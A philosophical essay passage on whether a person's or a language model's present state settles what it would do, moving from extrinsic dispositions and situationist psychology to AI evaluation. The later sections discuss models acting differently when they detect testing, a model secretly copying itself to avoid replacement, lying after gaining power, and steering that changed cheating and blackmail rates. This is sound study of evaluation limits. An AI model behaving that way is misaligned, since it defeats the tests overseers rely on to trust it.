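Even with powers, the thesis still needs the other two additions. Duplicates are sure to give the same answer only if their powers are not chancy and their surroundings are the same in every way that matters. Physicists can list what matters for an electron, such as the nearby charges, their distances and any magnetic field, but nobody has a comparable list for a clerk.

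## From 2002: how much lies in the situation

Nobody can list everything around the clerk that might affect her answer, but two debates bear on how much her surroundings matter. Philosophers have asked whether a thing can have some dispositions only because of its surroundings. Psychologists have measured how much people's behavior changes from one situation to another.

### Keys, cities and big brothers

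In "A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions" (2003), Jennifer McKitrick argued that exact duplicates under the same laws can have different dispositions. She listed four marks of a disposition and thought that a property with enough of them probably is one:

- it has a characteristic manifestation;
- certain circumstances typically bring the manifestation about;
- a certain counterfactual is typically true of things that have the property;
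- we can name the property with a phrase like "the disposition to break when struck".

Fragility has all four. So does a key's power to open the bank's front door, an example McKitrick took from Shoemaker. If someone put the key in the lock and turned it, the door would open. If the bank changes the lock overnight, the key loses this power, although it is intrinsically the same as it was yesterday. Weight is similar, since a bag of coins that would push a scale to six kilograms on Earth would push it to only one on the Moon. The bag also has an intrinsic disposition to push the scale to six kilograms *in the Earth's gravity*, which it keeps on the Moon. But that disposition is not its weight, because its weight has changed.

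Vulnerability is probably the most convincing case. Suppose a city has no defenses against bombers, and its government then builds a system outside the city that shoots down every approaching bomber. The city is no longer vulnerable to bombers, even though nothing inside it has changed.

Lewis took the opposite view of Willie, who is dangerous to mess with only because of his big brother, and attributed the disposition to the brother. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis admitted that requiring intrinsic bases could have an unwelcome consequence. If it had turned out that electrons repel one another partly because of the aether, a medium physicists once believed filled all of space, he would have had to say that electrons are not disposed to repel one another. He thought this risk was worth taking to avoid attributing the brother's disposition to Willie.

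Lewis may be right about Willie, and McKitrick about the city. Calling Willie "dangerous" suggests that he would do the damage himself, whereas calling a city "vulnerable" suggests nothing about where its protection would have to come from. Lewis's defenders could deny that vulnerability is a disposition, but since it has all four marks of a disposition, they would need a reason other than its being extrinsic.

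In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) offers a different definition, on which an object has a disposition if and only if it would interact with another object in a certain way under a certain condition. Park says that the key can still open the door after the bank changes the lock, because it would do so if someone put the old lock back. Likewise, the defended city is still vulnerable, because bombs would destroy it if its defenses failed. In McKitrick's example of visibility, clouds can make Saturn invisible without changing it, so its visibility seems extrinsic. Park answers that visibility isn't a disposition, since Saturn doesn't change when an astronomer looks at it.

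The reply about the key is too permissive. If we may imagine a different lock, almost any key can open almost any door, because someone could fit a lock to suit it. But a bank manager who asks which of two keys opens the front door wants to know about the lock that is there now.

Park also claims that McKitrick calls extrinsic dispositions causally inert, and objects that they therefore could not explain anything. But in the passage Park quotes, McKitrick rules out only *one* way of defending their causal role, and she had argued in 1999 that dispositions can be causes. Park's other objection is that a glass alone in the universe would still be fragile, although with nothing to strike it there would be no circumstances in which it could break. This is true, but McKitrick had explained that the "manifestation" of fragility can mean a type of event, which need never occur.

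### Moving the surroundings into the stimulus

Suppose the clerk would refuse a bribe at her counter only because there is a camera above it. An exact duplicate of her at a branch without cameras would accept, so the disposition to refuse a bribe when offered one is extrinsic. But both would refuse a bribe *offered under a camera* and accept one offered without a camera.

The same method works for McKitrick's other examples. If duplicates respond differently to a stimulus *S* because only one is in surroundings *E*, we can replace "would do *R* if *S*" with "would do *R* if *S* and *E*". McKitrick herself counts background conditions such as temperature and gravity among the circumstances in which a disposition shows itself. The thesis about the clerk's present state includes her surroundings in its "if" part for the same reason, so extrinsic dispositions don't refute it.

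However, this has two problems. The surroundings still help to make the shorter claim true, as Austin argued about powers, so part of what makes it true that the clerk would refuse an offer at her own counter is in the ceiling. There may also be no end to the conditions we have to add, as Goodman found with his match.

Another problem is that the more detail we put into the stimulus, the fewer occasions the disposition covers. Suppose we know that the clerk would refuse £50 from a certain stranger under a certain camera on a wet Tuesday. This doesn't help us predict what she would do on Wednesday unless something carries over from one situation to the other. People call her honest because they think something does, and psychologists have tested whether they are right.

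### Doris's case against broad traits

In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris argued that broad traits such as honesty and compassion predict much less than people think. In the chapter *Character and Consistency*, he says that someone with a trait should behave accordingly, in situations that call for it, with a probability markedly above chance. Doris knows that masks and finks cause problems for conditionals like this, but he wants a standard of evidence, not a definition. If crippling shyness always hides a man's friendliness, Doris thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who calls the man friendly.

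He also requires some of the evidence to come from "diagnostic" situations, in which many people behave differently. If nearly every clerk would refuse an offer made in front of the manager, we learn little about our clerk from her refusal there.

Doris argues against what he calls globalism, the view that people show their traits consistently across very different situations, that they show them stably when similar situations recur, and that good traits tend to go together. He rejects the first and third claims and accepts a version of the second. Instead of broad traits, he proposes "local" ones, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with friends. A clerk might reliably refuse bribes but also reliably pad her expenses. According to the review of *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Doris allows that some people have broad traits but thinks such traits are much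 rarer than we assume.

*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) relies in part on an experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, who left a dime in the coin return of a phone booth for some callers. As each of the 41 callers left the booth, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Of the 16 who found a dime, 14 helped her, but only 1 of the other 25 did. Blevins and Murphy (1974) and Weyant and Clark (1977) later ran similar experiments and did not find the effect.

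### Eleven thousand schoolchildren

The largest study in this tradition is much older. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, they collected the children's answers, secretly recorded them, and returned the papers the next day with a key so that the children could mark their own work. They could then identify cheating by checking whether any answers had changed. In another test, the children were asked to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which hardly anyone can do without peeping. Other tests gave them a chance to keep coins or exaggerate their results in athletic contests.

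Time's *Cheater Children* describes tests that May gave to 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. Even when teachers watched closely enough to make cheating almost impossible, 3 per cent of the children cheated. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, pupils began to pass notes.

Hartshorne and May reported in 1928 that a child's behavior on one kind of test poorly predicted the same child's behavior on another. The average correlation was about 0.23, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.23 means that a child who cheats on the first has about a 62 per cent chance of cheating on the second, compared with about 38 per cent for a child who doesn't cheat on the first. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depends on the situation and is not an "inner entity".

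Their figures also show that children behaved much the same way when the situation stayed the same. Copying from an answer key in March correlated at about 0.79 with copying from a key on a similar test in October. This fits Doris's account of local traits very well. But the 0.23 correlation is still positive, and when Roger Burton reanalyzed the data in 1963, he found evidence of a modest general tendency to be honest or dishonest.

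### Forty seminarians

In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and a Levite pass by an injured man before a Samaritan stops to help. Darley and Batson (1973) suggested in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* that the first two might have been busy men with appointments to keep, and tested the idea on 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary in December 1970.

Each student had to walk to another building to record a short talk, either on the parable or on jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some of them that they were late, some that the people there were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. The results were as follows:

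| What the student heard | Number of students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 63% |
| Ready for you now | 22 | 45% |
| Already late | 10 | 10% |

None of the measures of the students' religious attitudes predicted whether they helped. Among those about to speak on the parable, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Darley and Batson discounted this difference because it was not statistically significant. In 1975 Anthony Greenwald reanalyzed their data and argued that the data fit an effect of the parable better than no effect.

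The groups were very small. Only one of the ten students who were late offered help, so the true rate for such students could be anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent. There is no well-known direct replication. The correlation between hurry and helping was −0.37, so hurry accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in whether students helped. Other differences between the students could account for much of the rest. Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* started the modern debate, had criticized traits because their correlations with behavior rarely exceed about 0.3. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that several famous effects of situations on behavior amount to correlations of around 0.4, which is not much higher.

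Personality did seem to affect *how* students helped. Some of the 16 who offered help wouldn't leave the man alone, even after he explained that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest. Students with strictly orthodox beliefs were more likely to do this, and those who saw religion as a continuing search for meaning were less likely to. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 16 people.

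### Whose description of the situation?

The students who hurried past may not have been callous. Darley and Batson learned from interviews that nearly all of them had noticed the man, but many had not realised at the time that he might need help. Others seemed upset afterwards, and may have felt torn between helping him and keeping their promise to the experimenter, who was depending on them to arrive. All 40 students met the same man in the same doorway, but they seem to have understood the situation differently.

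Gopal Sreenivasan similarly argues in *Errors about errors* (2002) that experiments like these are poor tests of character, partly because they ignore how people understand their own situation. A child who pockets a coin left on a desk may think that people are entitled to keep what they find. We might call taking the coin dishonest, but it doesn't show that the child would take money from someone's purse.

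Rachana Kamtekar goes further in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*. She thinks we should explain people's actions by their character as a whole, including their beliefs, goals and values, rather than by separate traits. Suppose the clerk refuses every bribe but lets a hungry customer off a fee. Her reasons for doing both could fit together, even though a psychologist counting broken rules would call her behavior inconsistent.

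This reply helps defenders of character but makes their view harder to test. If we can always describe the situation so that the behavior is consistent, no behavior will count against a trait. To avoid this, we would have to find out how the clerk sees different situations before predicting what she will do in them.

Doris doesn't say clearly enough what counts as a situation, a criticism made in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If finding a dime makes a new situation, perhaps the weather does too. A local trait might then cover only a single occasion, and we could never observe it twice. Moving the clerk's surroundings into the stimulus led to the same problem.

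### Averages over many occasions

Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that psychologists had expected too much from single observations. A whole exam can measure what a student knows much better than one question does. When Epstein had students record their feelings and behavior every day for several weeks, the correlation between any two days was usually below 0.3. The correlation between averages, each taken over about 14 days, was often above 0.8.

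The mathematics is simple. Suppose the average correlation between single tests is *r*, and we compare a child's average score on one set of *k* tests with the same child's average on another set of *k*. If the tests are equally good measures, the correlation between the two averages is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.23 and nine tests in each set, this comes to about 0.73. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each test and leaves mostly what the tests have in common. So the data that seem to show that honesty barely exists also show that we can measure how honest a child is on average.

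But this doesn't help much in predicting what the child will do on one particular occasion. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between an average over many tests and behavior on a single new test cannot exceed the square root of *r*, which is about 0.48 here. A bank that employs a thousand clerks may be satisfied with good predictions of averages, but the clerk's colleagues, who say that she would refuse *this* offer, need a good prediction of a single act.

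What we average over also matters. Epstein's students mostly went through similar days, so his results are better evidence of stability over time than of consistency across situations. Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) measured the two separately in a study of conscientiousness among 63 college students, using 19 kinds of behavior such as punctuality and keeping tidy notes. Averaging over repeated occasions raised the correlation for the same kind of behavior at different times from about 0.29 to 0.65, but raised the correlation between different kinds of behavior only from about 0.08 to 0.13.

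### Stable patterns of change

Mischel drew a more interesting conclusion from such results than that personality hardly matters. With Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, he studied children at a summer camp, where observers recorded each child's behavior for an average of about 167 hours. They noted how each child responded to five kinds of event: teasing or a friendly approach from a peer, and praise, a warning or punishment from an adult.

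Two children could be equally aggressive overall but in different circumstances. One might lash out when other children teased him but accept an adult's warning calmly, while the other did the reverse. To test whether these patterns were real, Shoda, Mischel and Wright (1994) divided the observations in half and compared each child's pattern across the two halves. They first removed the effect of how most children responded to each event. For verbal aggression, the average correlation was nearly 0.5, so the way a child's aggression varied between situations was partly a stable feature of the child. Mischel and Shoda described personality in terms of such "if–then" patterns, for example "if an adult warns him, he shouts".

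This is close to Doris's local traits, but it treats a person's inconsistency as evidence about that person. If the clerk refuses gifts from strangers but accepts them from friends, an average would leave out that difference, which is the most useful thing we know about her.

William Fleeson (2001) reconciled this variability with broad traits. He asked students several times a day, for two to three weeks, how talkative, hardworking or friendly they had just been. The typical student showed nearly the whole range of behavior, from very quiet to very outgoing, but each student's average hardly changed. When Fleeson split each student's reports in half, the averages of the two halves correlated at about 0.9 across students. How much each student varied was also fairly stable. On his view, a trait is a distribution of behavior, so an extravert is outgoing more often than other people, but not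 always.

Fleeson relied on what people said about themselves, and *Character and Consistency* warns that such reports often have little connection with what observers see. Heck and colleagues (2018) partly answer this worry. They reanalyzed 16 studies in which 5,002 people could win money by lying about something only they had seen, such as the roll of a die. The researchers couldn't tell who had lied, but they could estimate how often people lied by comparing the number of reported wins with the number expected by chance. People who had described themselves as more honest and modest on a questionnaire lied less, with an odds ratio of 0.53. A broad trait thus predicted behavior on a single occasion, though far from perfectly.

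Beck and Jackson (2022) collected 5,971 reports from 104 students and tested, separately for each student, how well earlier moods, situations and times of day predicted when they would study, procrastinate or feel lonely. They could predict most students quite well using both personal and situational information, but the most useful information differed greatly from one student to another. There may therefore be no general list of what matters in a situation, even if there is a good list for each person.

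### What a weak correlation allows

None of this refutes the thesis that the clerk's present state settles what she would do in each fully described situation. Consider four clerks whose states completely determine their answers:

| Clerk | Offered cash | Offered a gift |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ben | Refuses | Accepts |
| Carla | Accepts | Refuses |
| David | Accepts | Accepts |

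Two of them refuse cash and two accept it, and in each pair only one refuses gifts. Knowing how a clerk responds to cash therefore doesn't help predict how that clerk responds to gifts. The correlation is zero, even though each clerk would respond to each kind of offer the same way every time.

A strong correlation doesn't support the thesis either. Suppose half the clerks in a bank each have a 90 per cent chance of refusing any given offer, and the other half each have a 10 per cent chance. The correlation between their answers to cash and to gifts would be 0.64, much higher than Hartshorne and May found, but no clerk's state would determine their answer to either offer.

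These correlations compare different people, while the thesis is about duplicates of one person. We can use them to judge whether a word like "honest" is a good summary of someone's state. It isn't for Ben and Carla, who are like Dummett's Jones if he would have run into a burning house but fled from a dog. If most people are like Ben and Carla, many disputes about whether someone is honest have no simple answer, even though there are definite answers about what that person would do.

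Experiments that assign people to situations at random can also support conclusions about what people would have done in situations they never faced. Suppose that each seminarian would definitely have helped or definitely not have helped in each condition, and that the percentages for the small groups hold for all 40 students. Then 63 per cent would have helped with time to spare and only 10 per cent when late, so at least 53 per cent would have helped in the first case but not in the second. But we can't tell which students these were, and nobody could find out by sending the same student down the alley again, since he would now recognize the man in the doorway.

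To test the thesis, we would need to put someone in the same state in the same situation more than once. Hartshorne and May's answer keys came closest, and even with a correlation of 0.79, some children copied in March and not in October, or the other way round. The scores don't distinguish a child who had changed over the summer from one who sat nearer the teacher the second time, or from one who had a certain chance of copying on each occasion.

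## From 2024: testing what language models are disposed to do

Anyone with a copy of a language model can return it to an earlier state as often as they like, which nobody can do with a schoolchild's mind. A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on examples to set its parameters, often billions of numbers, which define a mathematical function. The function takes a text as a series of short pieces called tokens and gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. Other software turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, often at random, and the process repeats.

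For such a model, the chance version of the thesis about present state holds almost by definition. Two copies with the same parameters, given the same text and the same settings for picking tokens, have the same chance of giving any particular reply. Philosophers and computer scientists have begun to use the theory of dispositions to work out what those chances are for texts that nobody has tried.

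### When does a model "try"?

In 2024 the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin asked what it means to say that a model *can* do something, such as add two-digit numbers. One success isn't enough, because a program that picked every token at random would occasionally get a sum right. One failure doesn't show that a model can't add, because it may succeed when the same question is worded differently.

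Harding and Sharadin argue that a model can reliably get sums right under some conditions, including some way of wording the questions, without being able to add, because a right answer can be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which happens to be the sum. In one of their real examples, an early language model called BERT did well on a test of whether one sentence follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as checking whether the sentences shared many words. Its score fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

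Their own definition borrows from the conditional analysis of ability. Roughly, a model can do something if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds *when it tries*. They don't assume that a model has a will. In their sense, a model "tries" to add when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. They suggest a test with two parts:

1. The output changes if someone changes the input in a way that matters to the sum, for example by replacing 23 with 24.
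2. The output stays the same if someone changes the input in a way that doesn't matter, for example by writing "plus" instead of the symbol.

The model told to say 57 fails the first part, because it would say 57 whatever the numbers were. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second part even if it happens to give 57, because rewording the prompt would probably produce a different number. A model can pass both parts, and so count as trying, but still get the sum wrong. To evaluate a model, testers discard the outputs on which it wasn't trying and measure how often it succeeded on the rest.

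This helps explain the effect of training a model to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think such training mostly changes how often the model tries to produce hate speech, for example, and not how well it would do if it tried. That is why users can often get around the training with an unusual prompt. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, even though it seems to have lost the ability. This is Lehrer's problem of the man who can't choose a red sweet. Harding and Sharadin could also require that an action by which the model would usually succeed be practically available to it, meaning that the model is reasonably likely to produce that action.

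This definition makes inability hard to establish. A model can add if, under *some* conditions, it would reliably succeed when it tried, and testers can test only a few of the possible ways to word a question. Ten thousand failures with different prompts show that the ability is hard to bring out, but the model might still have it.

### A curve instead of a score

A model may be able to write an abusive message but hardly ever do so. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat both what a model can do and what it tends to do as dispositions. How often a *capability* shows itself depends on how demanding the task is. How often a *propensity* shows itself depends on incentives, such as a sympathetic reason to break a rule. Both have the same form:

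*p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*)

Researchers measure a disposition using the probability of a behavior *v*, given the relevant features *π* of the situation and the relevant properties *θ* of the system. They keep the system the same, vary *π*, and record how the probability changes.

In their first illustration, *v* is a correct answer to an arithmetic problem, and *π* includes the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying the problem requires. The resulting curve might show that a model is nearly always right up to six steps and then quickly gets worse. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, usually yields only a single percentage. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to dipping eight different objects, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, into a cup of tea and reporting its temperature as 62.5 per cent because five of them reacted.

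A curve also avoids Manley and Wasserman's problem of how to weight cases. For the clerk who takes only bribes of at least £10,000, the curve jumps at £10,000 however we weight the offers.

The second illustration is supposed to concern honesty under pressure. Here *π* includes how well the user justifies a request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs that someone is monitoring the conversation. But Voudouris and colleagues propose to count instances of the model giving advice that its rules forbid. A model could give forbidden advice truthfully, or refuse and lie about why. The curve might therefore be an accurate measure of rule-following that is mislabeled as a measure of honesty.

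Like Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, Voudouris and colleagues think that a disposition has a causal basis, but they argue that we can measure the disposition without knowing how the basis works. For example, we can find out how hard a blow it takes to break a glass without knowing anything about molecular bonds. This seems right for the range of situations that researchers have sampled. But Voudouris and colleagues also want to extend the curves to situations that nobody can safely test, such as a request to plan a real attack. They compare this to how engineers estimate a material's strength from loads that don't break it.

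We can use a curve through the safe cases to predict the dangerous ones only if nothing new happens in between. The clerk who refuses everyone except one old school friend shows how this can go wrong. Voudouris and colleagues recognize that the main difficulty is finding features that safe and dangerous tasks share. We can measure the curve without knowing the mechanism, but knowing it might be the best reason to trust the part of the curve that nobody has measured.

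### Too much or too little

More of a capability is better, but an agent can go wrong by having too much or too little of a propensity such as caution. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious agent takes the first option and a reckless one takes the last, so only agents in between take the second, which has the highest average value.

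In their model, each question has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. The chance that an agent with propensity *θ* answers correctly is

*P* = *A* × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × *σ*(*a*(*u* − *θ*))

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* increases. The number *a* controls how sharply the chance falls near the limits, and *A* scales the result. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adjust both so that the chance is 1 in the middle of the band and about a half at each end. If there is no upper limit, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula turns into a standard model of ability from educational testing. Once we know the limits for enough questions, we can estimate *θ* as the value that makes the agent's actual answers most likely.

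They tried this on twelve language models and four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being introverted or extraverted, and giving answers without knowing enough. Another language model set the limits for each question, following written guidelines. Each of the twelve models answered the questions under seven instructions, ranging from a strong bias one way to a strong bias the other. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the bias in the instructions and the measured propensity was at least 0.9. The lowest was 0.12, for a model called Nemo that hardly responded to instructions about introversion.

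The method can therefore detect differences that researchers have deliberately created. But these propensities depend on more than a model's parameters, since a short instruction made the same model more cautious or more reckless without changing any parameters. We could count the instruction as part of the agent or as part of its surroundings. Voudouris and colleagues think either choice can be reasonable, as long as researchers say what they are measuring. If the instruction belongs to the surroundings, the parameters fix a different propensity for each instruction.

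Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. They rated the capabilities and propensities each question called for, and trained a program to predict success from the ratings. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. For questions from benchmarks the program had never seen, adding the propensity ratings raised the score by 0.019 on average and helped for ten of the twelve models. For new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

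In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues extended the approach to 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power and conformity, with the 8,376 questions in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. They have not yet used the battery to estimate any system's propensities. One language model wrote each question to fit a certain band of levels, and another assigned the question a band without access to the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions, and to within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. The scale has only seven levels, so the battery is still a rough instrument.

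### Asking the model what it would do

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask a model what it would do, which is like asking the clerk whether she would take a bribe. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers may be little evidence of how an AI agent would behave. An AI agent is a model with added software that lets it read files, run programs and send messages.

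Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a questionnaire that tells a model its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it will secretly copy itself. A real agent would find this news in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would ask it a yes-or-no question. It would have different information and many more possible actions. The questionnaire also relies on the model to predict its own behavior and report it truthfully. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say it is still an open question how well the answers carry over to real situations.

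### What past choices leave open

Watching what an agent does avoids these problems, but Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that it still leaves much of what the agent would do undetermined, even under assumptions that should help prediction. They assume that the agent always does what it expects to work best, that its expectations are correct in familiar surroundings, and that we know the results of each of its possible actions there.

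Suppose a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and 40 per cent of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. B helps all of these patients and A helps half. Each treatment helps a third of the other patients. Overall, B helps 60 per cent and A helps 40 per cent, so the AI chooses B. What would it choose for patients who also take a drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level?

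Among the 40 per cent of patients who would have been at that level anyway, B is known to help everyone and A half, which puts B ahead by 20 percentage points of all patients. Nobody has seen how either treatment works on the other 60 per cent at their new blood pressure. The AI's expectations about them could add up to 60 points to B's lead or subtract up to 60 from it. Its expected overall advantage for B could therefore be anything from −40 to +80 points, and we can't tell which treatment it would choose. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that fit everything we have observed. In one, B would help 80 per cent of all patients and A would help 20 per cent, while in the other B would help 40 per cent and A 80 per cent.

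They also prove that we can rule out an action in a case like this exactly when some alternative's known advantage is greater than the most it could lose in the unknown cases. If 80 per cent of patients had the relevant blood pressure to begin with, and the treatments worked just as well among them, B would be ahead by 40 points and could lose at most 20 among the rest, so we could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

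Seeing the agent in several environments can narrow the range further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that we can never rule out any action if we know only that something in the environment has changed, and not how. Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's expectations about familiar surroundings are only roughly right, the range in the example grows from between −40 and +80 points to between −55 and +88, under one precise definition of "roughly". If the AI might be pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with the results we measure, we can infer nothing from its past choices.

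In all these cases, the AI's beliefs and goal determine which treatment it would choose, unless it expects both to work equally well. The observer just doesn't know enough to predict the choice.

### When the behavior depends on the test

The medical AI behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models that may not. A hypothesis, in this setting, says how a model would behave in every possible interaction. The theorem has three assumptions:

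- Testers observe only a finite set of interactions.
- On some hypotheses, the model's behavior may depend on signs that someone is testing it, such as the format of a question.
- At least two hypotheses agree about every interaction in the test but disagree about others.

No test with those interactions can therefore show which of the two hypotheses is true. The probability of any transcript depends on how likely the tester is to send each message and how likely the model is to give each reply. These probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so any given set of results is just as likely under one as under the other.

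The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption and doesn't need the second. Moore had already proved something similar with machines that count their inputs. But signs of testing make the unwelcome hypothesis more believable, because a model that behaves well only in tests just has to recognize them, whereas Moore's rival machine has to keep count until the experiment is over. Santos-Grueiro cites studies in which language models behaved differently in response to signs of testing.

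A model can depend on such signs without hiding anything. Santos-Grueiro imagines agents crossing a grid that contains deadly lava, where every test layout has blue guardrails beside the safe path. Three agents pass the tests, although one avoids lava, another only follows guardrails, and the third takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails.

Santos-Grueiro still considers tests useful, because they can reveal failures and show how a model behaves within the range they cover. The difference between a model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use is also limited by how much information its input gives about which of the two it is in. If this information is *I*, measured using natural logarithms, and the two are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any kind of reply can differ between them by at most √(2*I*). For example, if *I* is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage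 points.

Testers can therefore learn more by making tests look like ordinary use. But the limit applies to averages, so a model that does something disastrous on one prompt in a million could easily stay within it, just as the faulty keypad would pass almost any random test.

### Could any test be enough?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a much stronger claim in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. This example applies the new riddle of induction to truth-telling instead of the color green. Anything observed before that date would fit both rules equally well, so Arvan concludes that no research can show whether a model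 will misbehave until it is too late. The date has passed, but the same argument can be made with a later one.

The argument seems to prove too much, because it would also rule out knowledge of people. All the clerk's honest acts so far fit the rule "be honest until the end of 2030". If that kept her colleagues from knowing that she would refuse a bribe after 2030, nobody could know much about what anyone will do. Two hypotheses can fit the same evidence without being equally likely. Arvan stresses that infinitely many bad rules fit any set of tests, but infinitely many good ones do too.

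Arvan might reply that we don't rely on such knowledge of people. He thinks police, armies and social pressure keep human behavior acceptable, and that AI will need something similar. But punishment deters only people who would respond to it, and our evidence that they would is finite too.

A better defense of Arvan is that we know less about models than about people. The clerk resembles many people whose whole lives we know about, whereas, as Arvan points out, no safety test has given a model real power over humanity. This is a good reason to be cautious about situations unlike any we have tested, but it doesn't show that tests can never be enough.

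Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, criticizes a different kind of skepticism about behavior. Some scientists worry that people too readily see minds in things, and say that an AI's behavior is no evidence of cognitive abilities unless we have some theoretical reason to expect them. For example, we might first want to know whether its words are connected to things in the world. Rushing argues that this rule, stated in terms of probabilities, has the absurd consequence that *failing* a task would be evidence that the AI has the feature the theory requires. The argument concerns abilities rather than future honesty, but it gives another reason not to dismiss behavior as evidence.

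Comparing results from different tests can also reveal a test's weaknesses. Suppose developers train a model on cases like those in one test, and its score on that test improves but its results on separate audits stay the same. Someone who had seen only the test score might conclude that the training had improved the model's behavior in general. The audits would give good reason to doubt this, even though no finite set of audits could rule out all but one hypothesis about how the model would behave in every situation.

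### Looking inside the model

When a model's behavior fits several hypotheses, evidence about its internal state might help us choose between them. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing something about the causal structure behind choices narrows the range of possible choices. Santos-Grueiro likewise thinks we would need evidence beyond inputs and outputs, but says it is still an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects lasting good behavior and not a habit limited to tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think researchers don't yet understand how models work internally well enough to evaluate their safety rigorously.

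In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) discusses experiments in which Sofroniew and colleagues changed patterns of activity that represent emotion concepts in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes affected how often the model cheated on tasks, used blackmail or flattered users, so the patterns are good candidates for part of a causal basis. But Zare argues that they don't show that the model has a character, which would require stable dispositions. We would need further tests, some of which might also examine the model's internal states, to find out whether its dispositions persist in new situations and when incentives change.

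Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that examining a system's internals could reveal its goals objectively. Suppose a mouse in a maze heads for some cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or something to stop its hunger. A program trained to recognize goals from a system's internal activity has to learn from examples, and Rajcic and Søgaard think it will have the same trouble telling a goal from a slightly more specific one. Even if they are right, the mouse's state could still determine where it would run in every maze, though there might be no single correct way to summarize this behavior as a goal.

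Copying a model's state is much easier than understanding it, and copying makes Moore's multiple experiments practical because testers can use a fresh copy for every test. But if one copy can tell that it is being tested, the other copies can too. As Santos-Grueiro points out, collecting more data from the same kind of test doesn't help to separate hypotheses that predict the same results on that test.
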